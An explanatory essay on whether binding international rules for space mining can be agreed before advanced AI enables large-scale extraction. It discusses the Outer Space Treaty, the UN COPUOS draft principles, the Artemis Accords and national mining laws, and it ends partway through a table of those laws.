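# Can binding rules on space resources be agreed before advanced AI makes large-scale extraction possible?

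## What space law says about resources, and why timing matters

Space resources are the non-living natural materials that people could extract in space, such as water ice, minerals and gases. The main law on them is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Negotiators finished it more than two years before the first crewed Moon landing, and it has no article on mining.

Suppose a company lands robots at an icy crater near the lunar south pole. The robots dig out ice and split it into hydrogen and oxygen, which the company sells as rocket propellant. A second company, from another country, announced plans for the same crater earlier but arrives some months later. *Space Mining in Practice*, a 2024 article by the international law professor Radi, works through nearly this case. The two companies would want to know whether either has priority, who could grant it, whether the first may keep the second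 out, and what happens when one company's dust ruins the other's machines. Radi thinks the treaty helps with some of these questions and not at all with others. The rest of the argument depends on which rules bind the first company on the day it lands, and who could change them before many more companies follow.

### What the treaty requires of a mining company

The treaty binds states, so it applies to the company only through a state. Under Article VI, a state must authorise and continuously supervise what its companies do in space, and it is internationally responsible for their activities just as it is for those of its own agencies. The company therefore needs its government's permission, and if it breaks the treaty's rules, other governments will complain to that government. The duty to authorise and supervise falls on the "appropriate" state, a term the treaty does not define, so states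 could disagree about which of them has that duty when a firm has its headquarters in one country and launches from another.

The company can operate there because Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, with free access to every area of a celestial body. The second company's robots have the same freedom, so the first company cannot simply keep them out of the crater. Article I also requires that exploration and use benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. States have never settled what a mining company must do to meet this requirement, and some read it as a duty to share the proceeds.

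The main limit is Article II, which bars nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Neither the company nor its government can own the crater. The largest legal dispute in the field is whether the company owns the ice in its tank.

Article IX requires states to act with due regard to the corresponding interests of other parties. If a government has reason to believe that its company's plans would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' activities, it must consult them before going ahead. A government that fears interference from someone else may ask for consultation. But the two sides do not have to agree, and the treaty sets up no court. The government whose company wants to dig also makes the first judgment on whether interference is likely.

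For mining, Article IX has a more serious gap. The duty to consult concerns interference with other states' *activities*. Using up a deposit that nobody else has started to mine interferes with no current activity, so a government could argue that it has nobody to consult. UN negotiators have noticed this. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), the text that states are now negotiating, includes due regard for countries that cannot yet mine but may wish to later. It also lists a clause on avoiding the depletion of resources, but among the provisions on which states had no common understanding.

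In Article XI, states agree to tell the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The article sets no deadline, so a government could plausibly comply by reporting after digging has begun. A duty to give notice beforehand was another clause in the 2025 draft on which there was no common understanding.

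There is little disagreement that, as Vylegzhanin, Yuzbashyan and Suvorov (2025) write, international space law applies to every activity in space but has not yet established a special regime for natural resources.

### Two readings of Article II

On the first reading, nobody can own the ground, but anyone who lawfully removes material from it can own that material. The United States' *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2023) is the fullest official statement of this view. Its argument is that states' freedom to use the Moon under Article I includes the freedom to exploit its resources, and that the ban in Article II covers resources only while they remain in place. Under Article VIII, whoever owns a launched object still owns it wherever it lands. The company therefore still owns its robots, and has whatever protection from interference comes with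 that ownership, but it does not acquire the soil under them.

The United States also points to past practice. In 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies. It has given lunar samples to many of the governments that now debate the matter, and private dealers have traded samples that the Soviet Union collected. The American position also has support elsewhere. In *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, Su (2022), writing from Wuhan University, argues that states adopted the ban to prevent conflicts over competing territorial claims, and that extracting a resource does not involve such a claim.

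On the second reading, extraction is itself a form of national appropriation. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, reports that some observers interpret the treaty this way. In the most workable version of this reading, mining is unlawful until states agree on an international regime to govern it. Few governments say this so flatly, but Belgium (2023) comes close. It argues that a national law letting companies take space resources assumes the state has some territorial basis for deciding who owns them, which Article II denies. If any state could grant ownership by statute, Belgium says, Article II would become "largely meaningless". Article I would be weaker too, because the benefits of space that all countries should enjoy lie most obviously in its resources.

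Russia's position is somewhere between the two. In its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, Russia accepts that extraction is a permitted use of outer space but denies that it creates ownership, even after removal, on the ground that the material never loses its extraterrestrial origin. On this view, the company at the crater may dig but does not own what it extracts. That comes close to a ban for a business, since a firm that cannot pass on title will struggle to sell propellant.

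The first reading seems stronger for small quantities, because it gives "use" in Article I an ordinary meaning and fits decades of sample collection. A strict version of the second reading would make that collection unlawful too, unless one reads into Article II an exception for science that it does not contain. Russia's argument from origin has a similar weakness, because no article of the treaty makes ownership depend on where a thing came from.

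The precedents are small, though, and the United States itself calls the practice limited. Removing a few kilograms of soil barely changes a crater. If a company removed all the ice, others would still have free access to the site but would find no ice there, and the difference between owning the deposit and having taken all of it would seem small. Even the wording that the United States wants in the UN principles, that extraction does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, allows that some extraction might.

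The National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) found that governments still disagreed over whether national mining laws comply with Article II. In July 2025, the "inherently" sentence was among the clauses on which they had not reached a common understanding. Negotiators provisionally added similar language to the draft that September, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a paper from an observer group that favours the change. A month later, negotiators had still not agreed on that language.

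### What makes a rule binding, and on whom

A binding rule is one that a state is legally obliged to follow. Rules for the crater could come from four kinds of source, which differ in whom they bind and how long they take to make.

A treaty binds the states that join it. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, took effect for Malaysia only when Malaysia ratified it in October 2025. Changing a treaty is harder than joining one. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. Radi counted 114 parties in early 2024, so an amendment would have needed 58 acceptances, and a mining state that refused it would have remained bound by the old text. Leaving is much quicker, because Article XVI lets a party withdraw on one year's notice.

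Customary law arises from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as legally required. It binds even states that have signed no treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Lawyers widely regard the ban on national appropriation as custom too, so a company could not escape it by registering in a country outside the treaty. Custom forms without drafting or a vote, which favors whoever goes first in space, because early miners and the governments that license them supply most of the practice. If other governments stay silent, the first reading of Article II could become settled law. Their protests at the UN make that less likely, or at least slower.

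On a subject like this one, a UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. Principles adopted this way are "soft law", meaning they create no legal obligation by themselves, and the preamble to the 2025 draft includes proposed wording to that effect. They can still lead to obligations. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, and a treaty four years later made its main ideas binding. A government can also write agreed principles into the licences it issues, which makes them binding on the companies that hold those licences.

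Domestic statutes bind a company most directly, because its own country's courts can enforce them. A legislature can also pass one without other countries' agreement. The United States did so in 2015, giving its citizens the right to own, use and sell the space resources they recover. But such a statute does not oblige other states to respect the title it grants. The American right is also conditional on the country's international obligations, so it depends on the first reading of Article II being correct.

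### Who could change the rules

The main forum for new rules is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which had 110 member states in 2026. Its Legal Subcommittee meets for about two weeks a year (Oosterveld and Campbell, 2021, *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*). Both bodies draft texts but cannot legislate. The General Assembly may adopt a text, and if it is a treaty, states may then ratify it.

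COPUOS decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no member state objects. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that delegations at the committee's June 2026 session argued over whether documents should use the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected earlier in the year. The session ended without an agreed report, and therefore without an agreed agenda for 2027. Martinez, whose organisation attends as an observer, adds that a larger membership gives the committee more legitimacy but makes consensus harder to reach and the agreed texts weaker.

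The consensus rule in COPUOS matters most for a treaty. The United States told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. While it holds that position, the United States can block a binding text in COPUOS by itself. Other states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would bind only those that joined, and the countries most able to mine might well stay out.

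### Why the order of events matters

Delegations to the UN talks have disagreed about when to set rules on space resources as well as what the rules should contain. According to UN COPUOS's *Updated summary by the Chair and Vice-Chair of views and contributions received* (2024), most delegations thought that developing the framework further would be beneficial, but they debated whether an international regime should exist before mining starts. The United States argued in 2023 that there was no need or practical basis for a more elaborate regime yet, because demonstration missions would come long before widespread extraction.

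That argument is reasonable if the gap is long, because rules for machines that nobody has built may fit them badly, and a few demonstrations would show what needs regulating. It weakens as the gap shrinks. Before mining starts, most governments do not know whether their own companies will be first at the good sites. Once it starts, some will know, and they will have investments to protect.

Artificial intelligence could change the length of that gap. *Transformative AI* means AI able to do most research, engineering and planning work, with effects on the economy as large as those of the industrial revolution. In a *short-timeline scenario*, it arrives by about 2030. Transformative AI might design mining robots, run the factories that build them and operate them on the Moon with little human labour, which could bring extraction forward by years or decades.

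*Large-scale extraction* means mining that could use up or occupy a large share of the best deposits or sites, whatever the tonnage. It excludes samples and demonstrations. Russia points out in its submission that the areas of the lunar surface suited to infrastructure may be finite. A modest fleet of robots in one small icy crater could therefore count as large-scale, while a bigger operation on an ordinary plain might not.

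Governments and scholars are pursuing or proposing three legal tracks. The first is a set of non-binding principles that a COPUOS working group is due to finish in 2027, according to the UN space office's page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. On the second track, the United States and its partners rely on national mining laws and the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that 61 countries had signed by April 2026. The third is a treaty with an international authority. It would build on the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few countries have ratified. Supporters of the three tracks disagree about how soon large-scale extraction could begin, how long binding law takes to make, and whether non-binding rules would hold once mining is profitable.

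## The case for the UN working group: agreed principles in 2027, further rules later

Of the three tracks, the UN working group has the widest membership and the nearest deadline. Any of the 110 COPUOS members may take part, and the group is due to agree on a set of principles in 2027. Steven Freeland, an emeritus professor of law, has led the drafting, first as vice-chair and now as chair. Freeland and the delegations that support this track hope to get every space power to accept one text before working out more detailed rules.

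### Why begin with a text that everyone can accept

The main argument is that the United States, China and Russia are all members of COPUOS. Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) write in *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* that no other global forum brings all the established and emerging space nations together to discuss space law and policy. If the first company at the icy crater is American and the second is Chinese, an American statute gives the Chinese company no reason to keep its distance. Neither do the Artemis Accords, because China has not signed them. If both governments had accepted the same wording on notice and consultation, each could at least hold the other to it in front of the other 108 members.

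A non-binding text also lets governments leave the ownership dispute unresolved. Russia and the United States can both promise to answer a worried neighbour's questions about an excavation without conceding anything on who owns the ice. Wording proposed for the preamble would protect them further by stating that the principles are not meant to affect states' existing rights and obligations. In treaty talks, the same governments would have to address ownership early because the answer would bind them.

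A General Assembly resolution also has the advantage of speed. It needs no ratification, so a government could start writing the principles into mining licences the week after the Assembly adopts them.

This approach has precedents. The 1963 declaration led to a treaty within four years, and in 2019 COPUOS adopted guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities by consensus, as Martinez notes. The 1963 case was easier than it looks, though, because only two countries could put anything into orbit at the time, and an agreement between them was most of what was needed.

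Governments also seem to take the group seriously. Eighteen states sent proposals for the first draft, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. They included China and Russia, as well as Japan, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates, which have their own space mining laws. The United States is not on the list, although it had set out its position in 2023.

A text acceptable to everybody may contain little that is new. Supporters can reply that rivals would still gain a shared procedure, which they now lack, and a starting point for further rules. The strength of that reply depends on the content of the clauses.

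### The mandate and the workplan

COPUOS agreed on the group's mandate in 2021. It has five points:

1. Collect information on the exploration, exploitation and use of space resources, including new technology and current practice.
2. Study the existing law, above all the Outer Space Treaty.
3. Assess the benefits of developing that framework further, possibly through additional international instruments.
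4. Develop a set of "initial recommended principles" for COPUOS to agree on by consensus, after which the General Assembly may adopt them.
5. Identify further work and recommend next steps, which may include "potential rules and/or norms" and may cover the sharing of benefits.

The last two points read like a compromise. States that want an international regime got a commitment to discuss next steps, while states that do not want one got principles that are only recommended.

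The group settled its workplan in 2022, and the plan covers the five years after that.

| Year | What the workplan scheduled | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gather states' submissions and begin discussing existing law | Circulated the first submissions |
| 2024 | Assess the benefits of further rules; hold an international conference | Held the conference; asked its chair and vice-chair for a first draft |
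| 2025 | Exchange views on developing principles | Discussed a first draft from March; published updates in July, October and December |
| 2026 | Have the chair and vice-chair prepare a draft; collect views on next steps | Published more drafts in April and a consolidated one in September |
| 2027 | Finish the principles and a final report | Due to meet in April |

The first draft came out in March 2025, a year before the plan required one. By the end of the April 2027 session, delegations should have had three annual sessions with a draft to discuss, compared with at most two under the original plan.

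### From the first draft to the September 2026 text

COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) has two parts. The first contains ten principles, on subjects such as safety, environmental protection, priority for science and responsibility for private companies. Freeland thought that states had a common understanding, "in general terms", of the concepts in the headings. In the text under the headings, square brackets mark wording that is not yet settled. The second part lists provisions on which states lacked even a general common understanding, including one that would let a state declare a temporary safety zone around a mining site.

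Negotiators could draw on the *Building Blocks* for an international framework, which the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group adopted in 2019. That group brought together officials, companies and academics outside the UN. The *Building Blocks* recommended regulating in increments as technology and practice develop, which is close to the UN group's plan. They also proposed letting an operator register a priority right to search for or recover resources in a limited area for a limited time. The UN drafts of March and July 2025 contain no such right, so they would not determine which of the two companies has priority at the crater.

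The May 2025 session went slowly. The working group had five formal meetings and four informal ones of an hour each, and the tracked changes that UNOOSA posted from the session cover only the preamble and the headings. Freeland and Ahmed worked these into the July draft and added new proposals from member states. Under one proposal, states would consider a special international body to check compliance. Another would replace the preamble with a longer introduction that cites the Hague group and the Artemis Accords as earlier efforts and includes a request that states apply the principles voluntarily. The clauses on appropriation, information and consultation kept their exact March wording.

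Updated drafts followed on 15 October and 17 December. In April 2026 the group changed its method and agreed to go through the text in order, starting with the preamble and the definitions. According to the UN transcript, Freeland told the Legal Subcommittee that the two chairs would publish an updated text within a week and a consolidated text in all the UN's official languages by early September.

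The consolidated draft appeared alongside a meeting on 24 September. Ünüvar (2026), a law lecturer who advises an observer organisation at COPUOS, describes it in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*. Some earlier drafts had many brackets and were hard for outsiders to follow. In this one, Freeland selected, combined or removed the competing alternatives. Ünüvar sees agreement emerging around some of the wording, but Freeland made these choices as chair, and member states may still revise any of them.

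### Three clauses that a mining company would notice

Principle 2, on appropriation, largely repeats Article II of the treaty. The important words in the 2025 drafts are in brackets. One set would extend the ban to the appropriation of "any part of" outer space, and a line proposed for the July preamble describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space". Together, these words would extend the ban to the ice itself. The American side's "inherently" sentence, still not agreed in October 2025, would do the opposite.

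Either wording would settle the ownership dispute largely in one side's favour, so a text that Russia and the United States can both accept will probably omit the two wordings, or qualify them so heavily that neither settles the dispute. The company at the crater would still not know whether all governments accept that it owns the ice in its tank.

Under Principle 8 of the first draft, a government "shall" consult in good faith when a worried government asks it to. This is a useful addition to Article IX of the treaty, which does not spell out a duty to respond. But the provisions without common understanding included a version of the treaty's own duty to start consultations before a potentially harmful dig. It is a bad sign that states found it hard to repeat a duty that the treaty's parties already owe one another, although the treaty duty would survive because Principle 1 calls for full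 compliance with existing law.

Principle 8 also has brackets around the word "potentially" in the phrase about harmful interference. Without that word, a company's government could wait to consult other states until harm was fairly certain. Other brackets leave open whether it must consult only the state that asked or every interested state.

Principle 7 covers information sharing. Article XI of the treaty sets no deadline for reports, but the March draft calls for them "in a timely manner". Those words are not in brackets, so they were apparently easy to accept. The treaty's escape clause, "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", is in brackets, as is a new requirement to state how long an activity will last. The disputed proposal for notice before digging would require a government to publish the planned location, the measures it has taken to prevent interference, and perhaps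 an environmental assessment. This would help the second company more than the rest of Principle 7 would, because a report that arrives during the dig comes too late for the company to change its plans.

Principle 9 is less disputed but may have the most practical effect. It would have a government set up an authorisation procedure, review each company's plans comprehensively, and grant permission before work starts. The treaty already requires authorisation and supervision but gives no procedure. The open question in 2025 was what the review must include, and the draft had an environmental impact assessment and a duty to consider cultural heritage and indigenous peoples in brackets.

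Under the disclaimer proposed for the preamble, none of these clauses would bind anyone by itself, and Ünüvar also describes the September text as non-binding. Most clauses still use "shall", the usual verb in treaties, which is a little odd for a non-binding text. In July 2025 delegations had not decided whether states "shall" or "should" be guided by the principles.

### About twenty to thirty hours a year

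The published schedules allow a rough estimate of how long delegations have to negotiate. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) lists seven informal meetings of the group in April 2026, totalling eight hours. The group also held four formal meetings during the session. These shared the day with the Subcommittee's other business, so a fair guess is one to three hours each.

Between annual sessions, the group meets online. It scheduled four such meetings between September 2025 and March 2026, and may hold up to six before April 2027. UNOOSA listed the September 2025 meeting at an hour and a half. If the others are similar, the sum looks like this:

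| | Year to April 2026 | Year to April 2027, if the session is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Online meetings between sessions | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Informal meetings around the session | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Formal meetings | 4 to 12 hours | 4 to 12 hours |
| Total | 18 to 26 hours | 21 to 29 hours |

Twenty to thirty hours is three or four working days. If all 110 members shared the time equally, each would have 11 to 16 minutes a year to discuss ten principles, a preamble and a set of definitions. Most delegations will speak for much less, and much of the bargaining happens in corridors and by email. Still, the limited meeting time helps explain why the group spent its 2025 session on headings.

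More meeting hours would cost little compared with almost anything else that governments do in space, and the group has already doubled its informal time around the annual session, from four hours in 2025 to eight in 2026. But informal meetings put delegations that do not work in English at a disadvantage. Martinez reports that the UN's shortage of money has moved much of the substantive work at COPUOS into informal consultations without interpretation. A government that could not follow the talks has more reason to object at the end, and under consensus a single objection is enough to block agreement.

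### The cash shortage and the missing agenda

The UN is short of cash mainly because some member states pay their dues late or not at all. In 2025 the Legal Subcommittee met from 5 to 16 May (COPUOS 2025). In 2026 it met formally for six days, from 15 to 22 April, with two days of informal meetings on either side. Speakers had four minutes in the general debate and three on any other item. UNOOSA has less money and fewer staff than before, and at the full committee's June session it could not finish some documents until the last afternoon.

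That session ended without an agreed report, and the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows much of how that happened. Italy, in the chair, warned that the money would run out at seven in the evening. Delegations then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, spending much of the time on whether a paragraph recorded a decision, a procedure or only a view.

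By the evening they had accepted the procedural parts and the decisions, but had no time for the summaries of what states had said. The chair offered to write the summaries alone, using language the Legal Subcommittee had accepted in April. The United States rejected that language, while China, Egypt and Mexico wanted to keep its caveat that the new format set no precedent. The United States had also declined to agree to the schedule of work for 2027.

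Supporters of the working group can fairly say that this quarrel was about the format of a report. Two months earlier, the Legal Subcommittee had endorsed the group's own report without objection. Other groups under COPUOS did worse in June. The group on long-term sustainability could not agree on its workplan, and an expert group on tracking objects in space could not agree on its recommendations.

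States can fail to agree even on a summary of their own discussion, so they can also fail to agree on who may mine the Moon. The principles raise some of the same disputes. A clause on training and technology transfer, proposed in July 2025, repeatedly uses "developing countries", a term the United States rejects. Negotiators could find a substitute, though they tried several in June and none worked.

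Italy was to consult governments over the following months about the missing agenda and schedule for 2027, aiming to agree on replacements at the General Assembly in October 2026. The Assembly normally approves these in the autumn. In 2025 its Fourth Committee, which handles space, debated the subject from 29 to 31 October, according to UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025). The Assembly then approved agenda items for the Legal Subcommittee in a resolution of 5 December, according to Intersputnik, a satellite organisation that attends the sessions.

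A late agreement would not necessarily prevent the group from holding its April session. COPUOS fixed the dates of the 2026 session by written procedure on 5 March, less than six weeks before it opened. The group also held its September meeting despite what happened in June, and Ünüvar still expected the Subcommittee to meet in April 2027.

### The earliest calendar

If the Legal Subcommittee has an agenda in time, the General Assembly could adopt the principles as early as December 2027, either as a separate resolution or in some other form. The working group would first need to finish them at the April session. COPUOS would then need to agree to them by consensus at its mid-year session, and the Fourth Committee would take them up around the end of October.

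The schedule leaves little room for delay. If the working group narrowly fails to agree in April, COPUOS could perhaps settle the remaining differences between then and its own session, since the mandate leaves the final agreement to the full committee. After that, the next regular opportunity would be a year later, so the principles would reach the Assembly in late 2028. A short text that mostly restates the treaty could get there in 2027, but 2028 looks somewhat more likely for a text with much content.

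A large UN space conference in 2027 could help the working group agree on principles. Italy, with thirty co-sponsors listed in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026), has proposed holding the conference, called UNISPACE IV, in Vienna for the sixtieth anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. Ministers there might want something to announce, and a set of principles on space resources would suit them. The June session did not reach consensus on holding the conference, and the chair proposed using a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Austria has offered a significant sum as host, but Martinez writes that other states would have to cover a shortfall. Preparing for the conference would also take up time that the same diplomats need for the working group.

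### What "further rules later" would require

Under Principle 10 of Freeland's first draft, states may review and amend the principles through COPUOS as mining develops. A longer version of Principle 10 lists subjects for future work, including benefit sharing, liability for damage, transfer of ownership rights and an international licensing mechanism. In 2025, states had not agreed on that list.

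Some practical coordination may come sooner from the Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation, a separate COPUOS body that deals with lunar activities in general. In June 2026 its co-chairs submitted a paper on a possible international mechanism for such activities. If missions told one another where and when they planned to land, a second company heading for the same site could avoid a wasted trip, even if states disagree about Article II. Like the working group, the team is short of time, with about six hours of meetings scheduled across April and June 2026. It also cannot impose anything, and it consults within existing national and international law.

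The working group has no mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It may recommend developing rules, and its final report is due in 2027. COPUOS would then have to agree to start new talks, which the United States, given its current position, would probably block. Even if that position changed immediately, the working group's history suggests that talks would be slow. It received its mandate in 2021, spent 2022 on a workplan, and is due to finish a non-binding text in 2027. A successor that started in mid-2027 and took as long would produce a treaty text, still to be ratified, in 2033, about three years after transformative AI arrives in the short-timeline scenario.

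## The case for coalitions and national mining laws

The United States, Luxembourg and several like-minded governments have passed their own mining laws without waiting for the UN talks. They have also signed the Artemis Accords, named after NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. They believe that companies need legal certainty before they invest, and that experience will show what further rules are needed. They also see no reason to give a veto to states that disagree with them.

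### Why these governments did not wait

A company that plans to sell lunar propellant has to raise money years before it lands. Its investors and customers will want to know whether it will legally own the propellant. A national statute can settle this before the first launch, at least in the courts of one country. President Trump made this argument in an executive order of April 2020, printed beside the American mining statute in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. According to the order, uncertainty about the right to recover and use space resources had discouraged some companies from taking part in lunar exploration.

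Luxembourg had already built an industrial policy on the same idea. The Luxembourg Space Agency's *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017) advertised a law under which private operators could "be confident about their rights" to what they extract. In Kriening's interview *Étienne Schneider on Why Europe Needs a Space Resources Law* (2026), the former economy minister who promoted the law says that it unlocked investment and that Europe as a whole should have one. When Japan's parliament passed a similar law, the founder of the Tokyo lunar company ispace (2021) welcomed it.

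All of these people had a stake in the answer, and the executive order names no company that stayed away. Legal title is also far from enough to make a mining business work. Planetary Resources, an American asteroid-mining company in which Luxembourg's government had taken a stake, ran short of money and was sold in 2018, three years after Congress had granted the right it wanted. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that doubtful title makes a risky investment worse. That seems right, and a statute is an easy way for a government to remove some of the doubt.

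The stronger argument is that negotiators who fixed a minimum distance between lunar mines today would be guessing. Nobody has run a mine on the Moon, so nobody knows how far apart two mines need to be or how much dust a working excavator throws onto neighbouring sites.

National laws have also pushed the UN to act. *Международно-правовые и национальные аспекты регулирования деятельности по добыче космических ресурсов* (Павлова and Ключникова, 2026) criticises the unilateral laws and calls for a binding framework convention instead. Yet it describes the American act of 2015 as a catalyst for the international discussion and finds no direct breach of the Outer Space Treaty in it. The Legal Subcommittee decided the following year to give space resources their own agenda item. Without the act, there might be no draft principles.

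Coalitions can also reach agreement faster than the UN. The April 2020 order required the State Department to seek joint statements and arrangements with other countries, and eight governments signed the Accords that October. The UN working group will have taken six years from mandate to text if it meets its 2027 deadline. The comparison unfairly favors the Accords, because eight friendly governments agree more easily than 110 governments that include rivals. Supporters of coalitions would answer that this is why negotiations should start with the eight and leave the text open for others to sign.

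### What the signatories promise

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) is a seven-page document that describes itself as a "political commitment". Its final section notes that it is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. It never uses the word "shall". Signatories "affirm", "intend" and "commit", which is more modest language than in the UN draft, which is also non-binding.

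In Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, which covers space resources, signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", a statement on which COPUOS members could not agree. They say extraction should comply with the Outer Space Treaty, and they commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about it. They also intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including at COPUOS. The section doesn't limit how much anyone may extract or include a procedure for deciding who may mine where.

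Section 11 introduces safety zones, the areas in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The government behind the operation sets the zone's size using accepted scientific and engineering principles. It should promptly tell the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it establishes, changes or ends a zone, and it must explain the basis for the area to any signatory that asks, subject to its own national rules. The other signatories commit to respect "reasonable" zones, and to give notice and coordinate before they operate inside one.

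On paper, a zone only requires newcomers to talk first. It does not give anyone the right to keep them out, because the signatories also commit to free access to all areas of celestial bodies. The worry is that zones could keep newcomers out in practice, since the text sets no maximum size and names nobody to decide whether a zone is reasonable. A zone ends when the operation ends, so a mine that runs for thirty years would have a zone for thirty years. *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities*, a study of how such zones have worked on Earth and might work in space, explains that they are controversial because implementing them could violate the ban on appropriation. It also treats them as essential to the Accords' plan for resources. It is hard to see how the plan would work without something similar, since two excavators cannot safely share a pit without an agreed distance between them.

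The Accords cover less than most discussion of them suggests. Section 1 applies them to civil activities by the signatories' civil space agencies, which are to pass the principles on to "entities acting on their behalf" through contracts and mission planning. A company that digs ice for NASA would be covered through its contract, but one that digs ice to sell to another company would be covered only if its government put the principles into its licence.

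### From 8 signatories to 77

The number of Artemis Accords signatories has risen quickly, especially since the spring of 2026. Space4Peace's *Moon mining is getting closer to reality* gives 55 for June 2025. NASA (2026) welcomed Botswana as the 68th a year later. Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, reported the 77th, and NASA had announced no later signatures by early December.

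| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2020 | 8 |
| June 2025 | 55 |
| April 2026 | 61 |
| 25 June 2026 | 68 |
| 17 July 2026 | 70 |
| 14 September 2026 | 72 |
| 25 September 2026 | 76 |
| 19 October 2026 | 77 |

The Artemis Accords gained fewer than one signatory a month up to June 2025, but between two and three a month from April to October 2026. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino all joined within eleven days that September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). The signatories include every G7 country and India.

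The number of signatories shows how many governments have endorsed one reading of the Outer Space Treaty, which carries some weight in disputes over what the treaty means. It shows much less about what they have agreed to do. San Marino, for example, gives up nothing by signing and is unlikely to mine the Moon any time soon.

Countries make deeper commitments when they join the Artemis programme than when they sign the Accords. Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024) points out that people often confuse the two. Each government individually signs the same Accords text. To join the programme, a country signs a separate bilateral agreement with NASA that sets out what it will contribute and receive. In 2024, for instance, Japan agreed to supply a pressurised rover, and NASA agreed to take two Japanese astronauts to the lunar surface.

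Agreements of this kind can be legally binding, and under Section 2 of the Accords they should refer to the Accords and include provisions for carrying out the principles. A safety-zone rule that is only a political commitment among 77 states could therefore become a legal obligation between two of them, though the other 75 would gain no legal rights from it.

The coalition also gained signatories as it lost one of its largest joint projects. Moon Monday's *Achievements and shortfalls in global lunar exploration this half year* reports both the total of 68 signatories and the cancellation of the Gateway, a station that NASA and several partners had planned to build in lunar orbit.

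The Accords' signatories started working groups in 2023 on how to apply the principles to actual missions. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) describes them as developing practical expectations for lunar missions without amending the treaty or creating an enforcement body. If they agreed on a standard distance between landing sites, for example, they would have made more progress on that point than COPUOS has.

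### China, Russia and the other lunar coalition

Five countries had landed a working spacecraft softly on the Moon by the end of 2025: the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan. Three of them have signed the Accords. China and Russia have not, and China is the only country to have brought back lunar samples in the past fifty years.

China and Russia have their own project, the International Lunar Research Station. They signed a memorandum on it on 9 March 2021, according to the *International Lunar Research Station Guide for Partnership* (2021). The guide describes research facilities on the lunar surface, in lunar orbit or both, able to run for long periods without people, for purposes including the "exploration and use of the Moon". Russia's main task is to provide a nuclear power plant, which Moon Monday puts at 5 kilowatts, with launch in three parts planned for the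 next decade. That is about as much power as two electric kettles use, so the Russian contribution at least does not point to large-scale mining soon.

The Russian-Chinese lunar station project has fewer members than the Accords. In October 2026, Russia's space corporation Roscosmos counted 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations, according to RIA Novosti's *Еще одна страна присоединилась к проекту российско-китайской лунной станции* (2026). A month later, Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) gave a combined total of 17 countries and organisations, plus more than 50 research institutions.

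Countries' levels of commitment vary here too. In 2024 Marc Julienne, a China specialist at the French Institute of International Relations, told SpaceNews that China had signed a cooperation agreement on the station only with Egypt. South Africa and Pakistan had signed memoranda of understanding, while Venezuela, Belarus and Azerbaijan had signed joint statements, which carry less weight.

A country can join both coalitions. SpaceNews listed Thailand among the station's partners in mid-2024, and Thailand signed the Accords that December. If the two groups had incompatible rules on mining, a country in both, such as Thailand, would be the first to notice.

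China and Russia have not published the station's principles, so it is unknown whether the two sets of rules are incompatible. The Secure World Foundation expects the principles to resemble the Accords, since both projects plan to build permanent installations and extract lunar water and minerals. Chinese and American operators would have the same engineering reasons to want a reasonable distance between their machines, which favours similar rules. But Russia rejects private ownership of extracted material, so the rules probably differ on ownership.

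Chinese practice is also a little closer to the American reading than one might expect. In April 2025 China's space agency granted scientists from institutions in six countries, including the United States, access to the lunar soil that Chang'e-5 brought back, and it continues to take applications. By deciding who may study the samples and on what terms, the agency is at least exercising control over removed material, though this falls far short of endorsing commercial sale.

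### Six national mining laws

Space4Peace counted six countries whose laws let private companies apply for a licence to exploit space resources: the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Brazil (2024) and Italy (2025). Most of the debate concerns the first four.

| Country and year | Right granted | Who licenses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Citizens may possess, own, transport, use and sell what they obtain | The act names no agency | Federal authorisation and continuing supervision; US international obligations |
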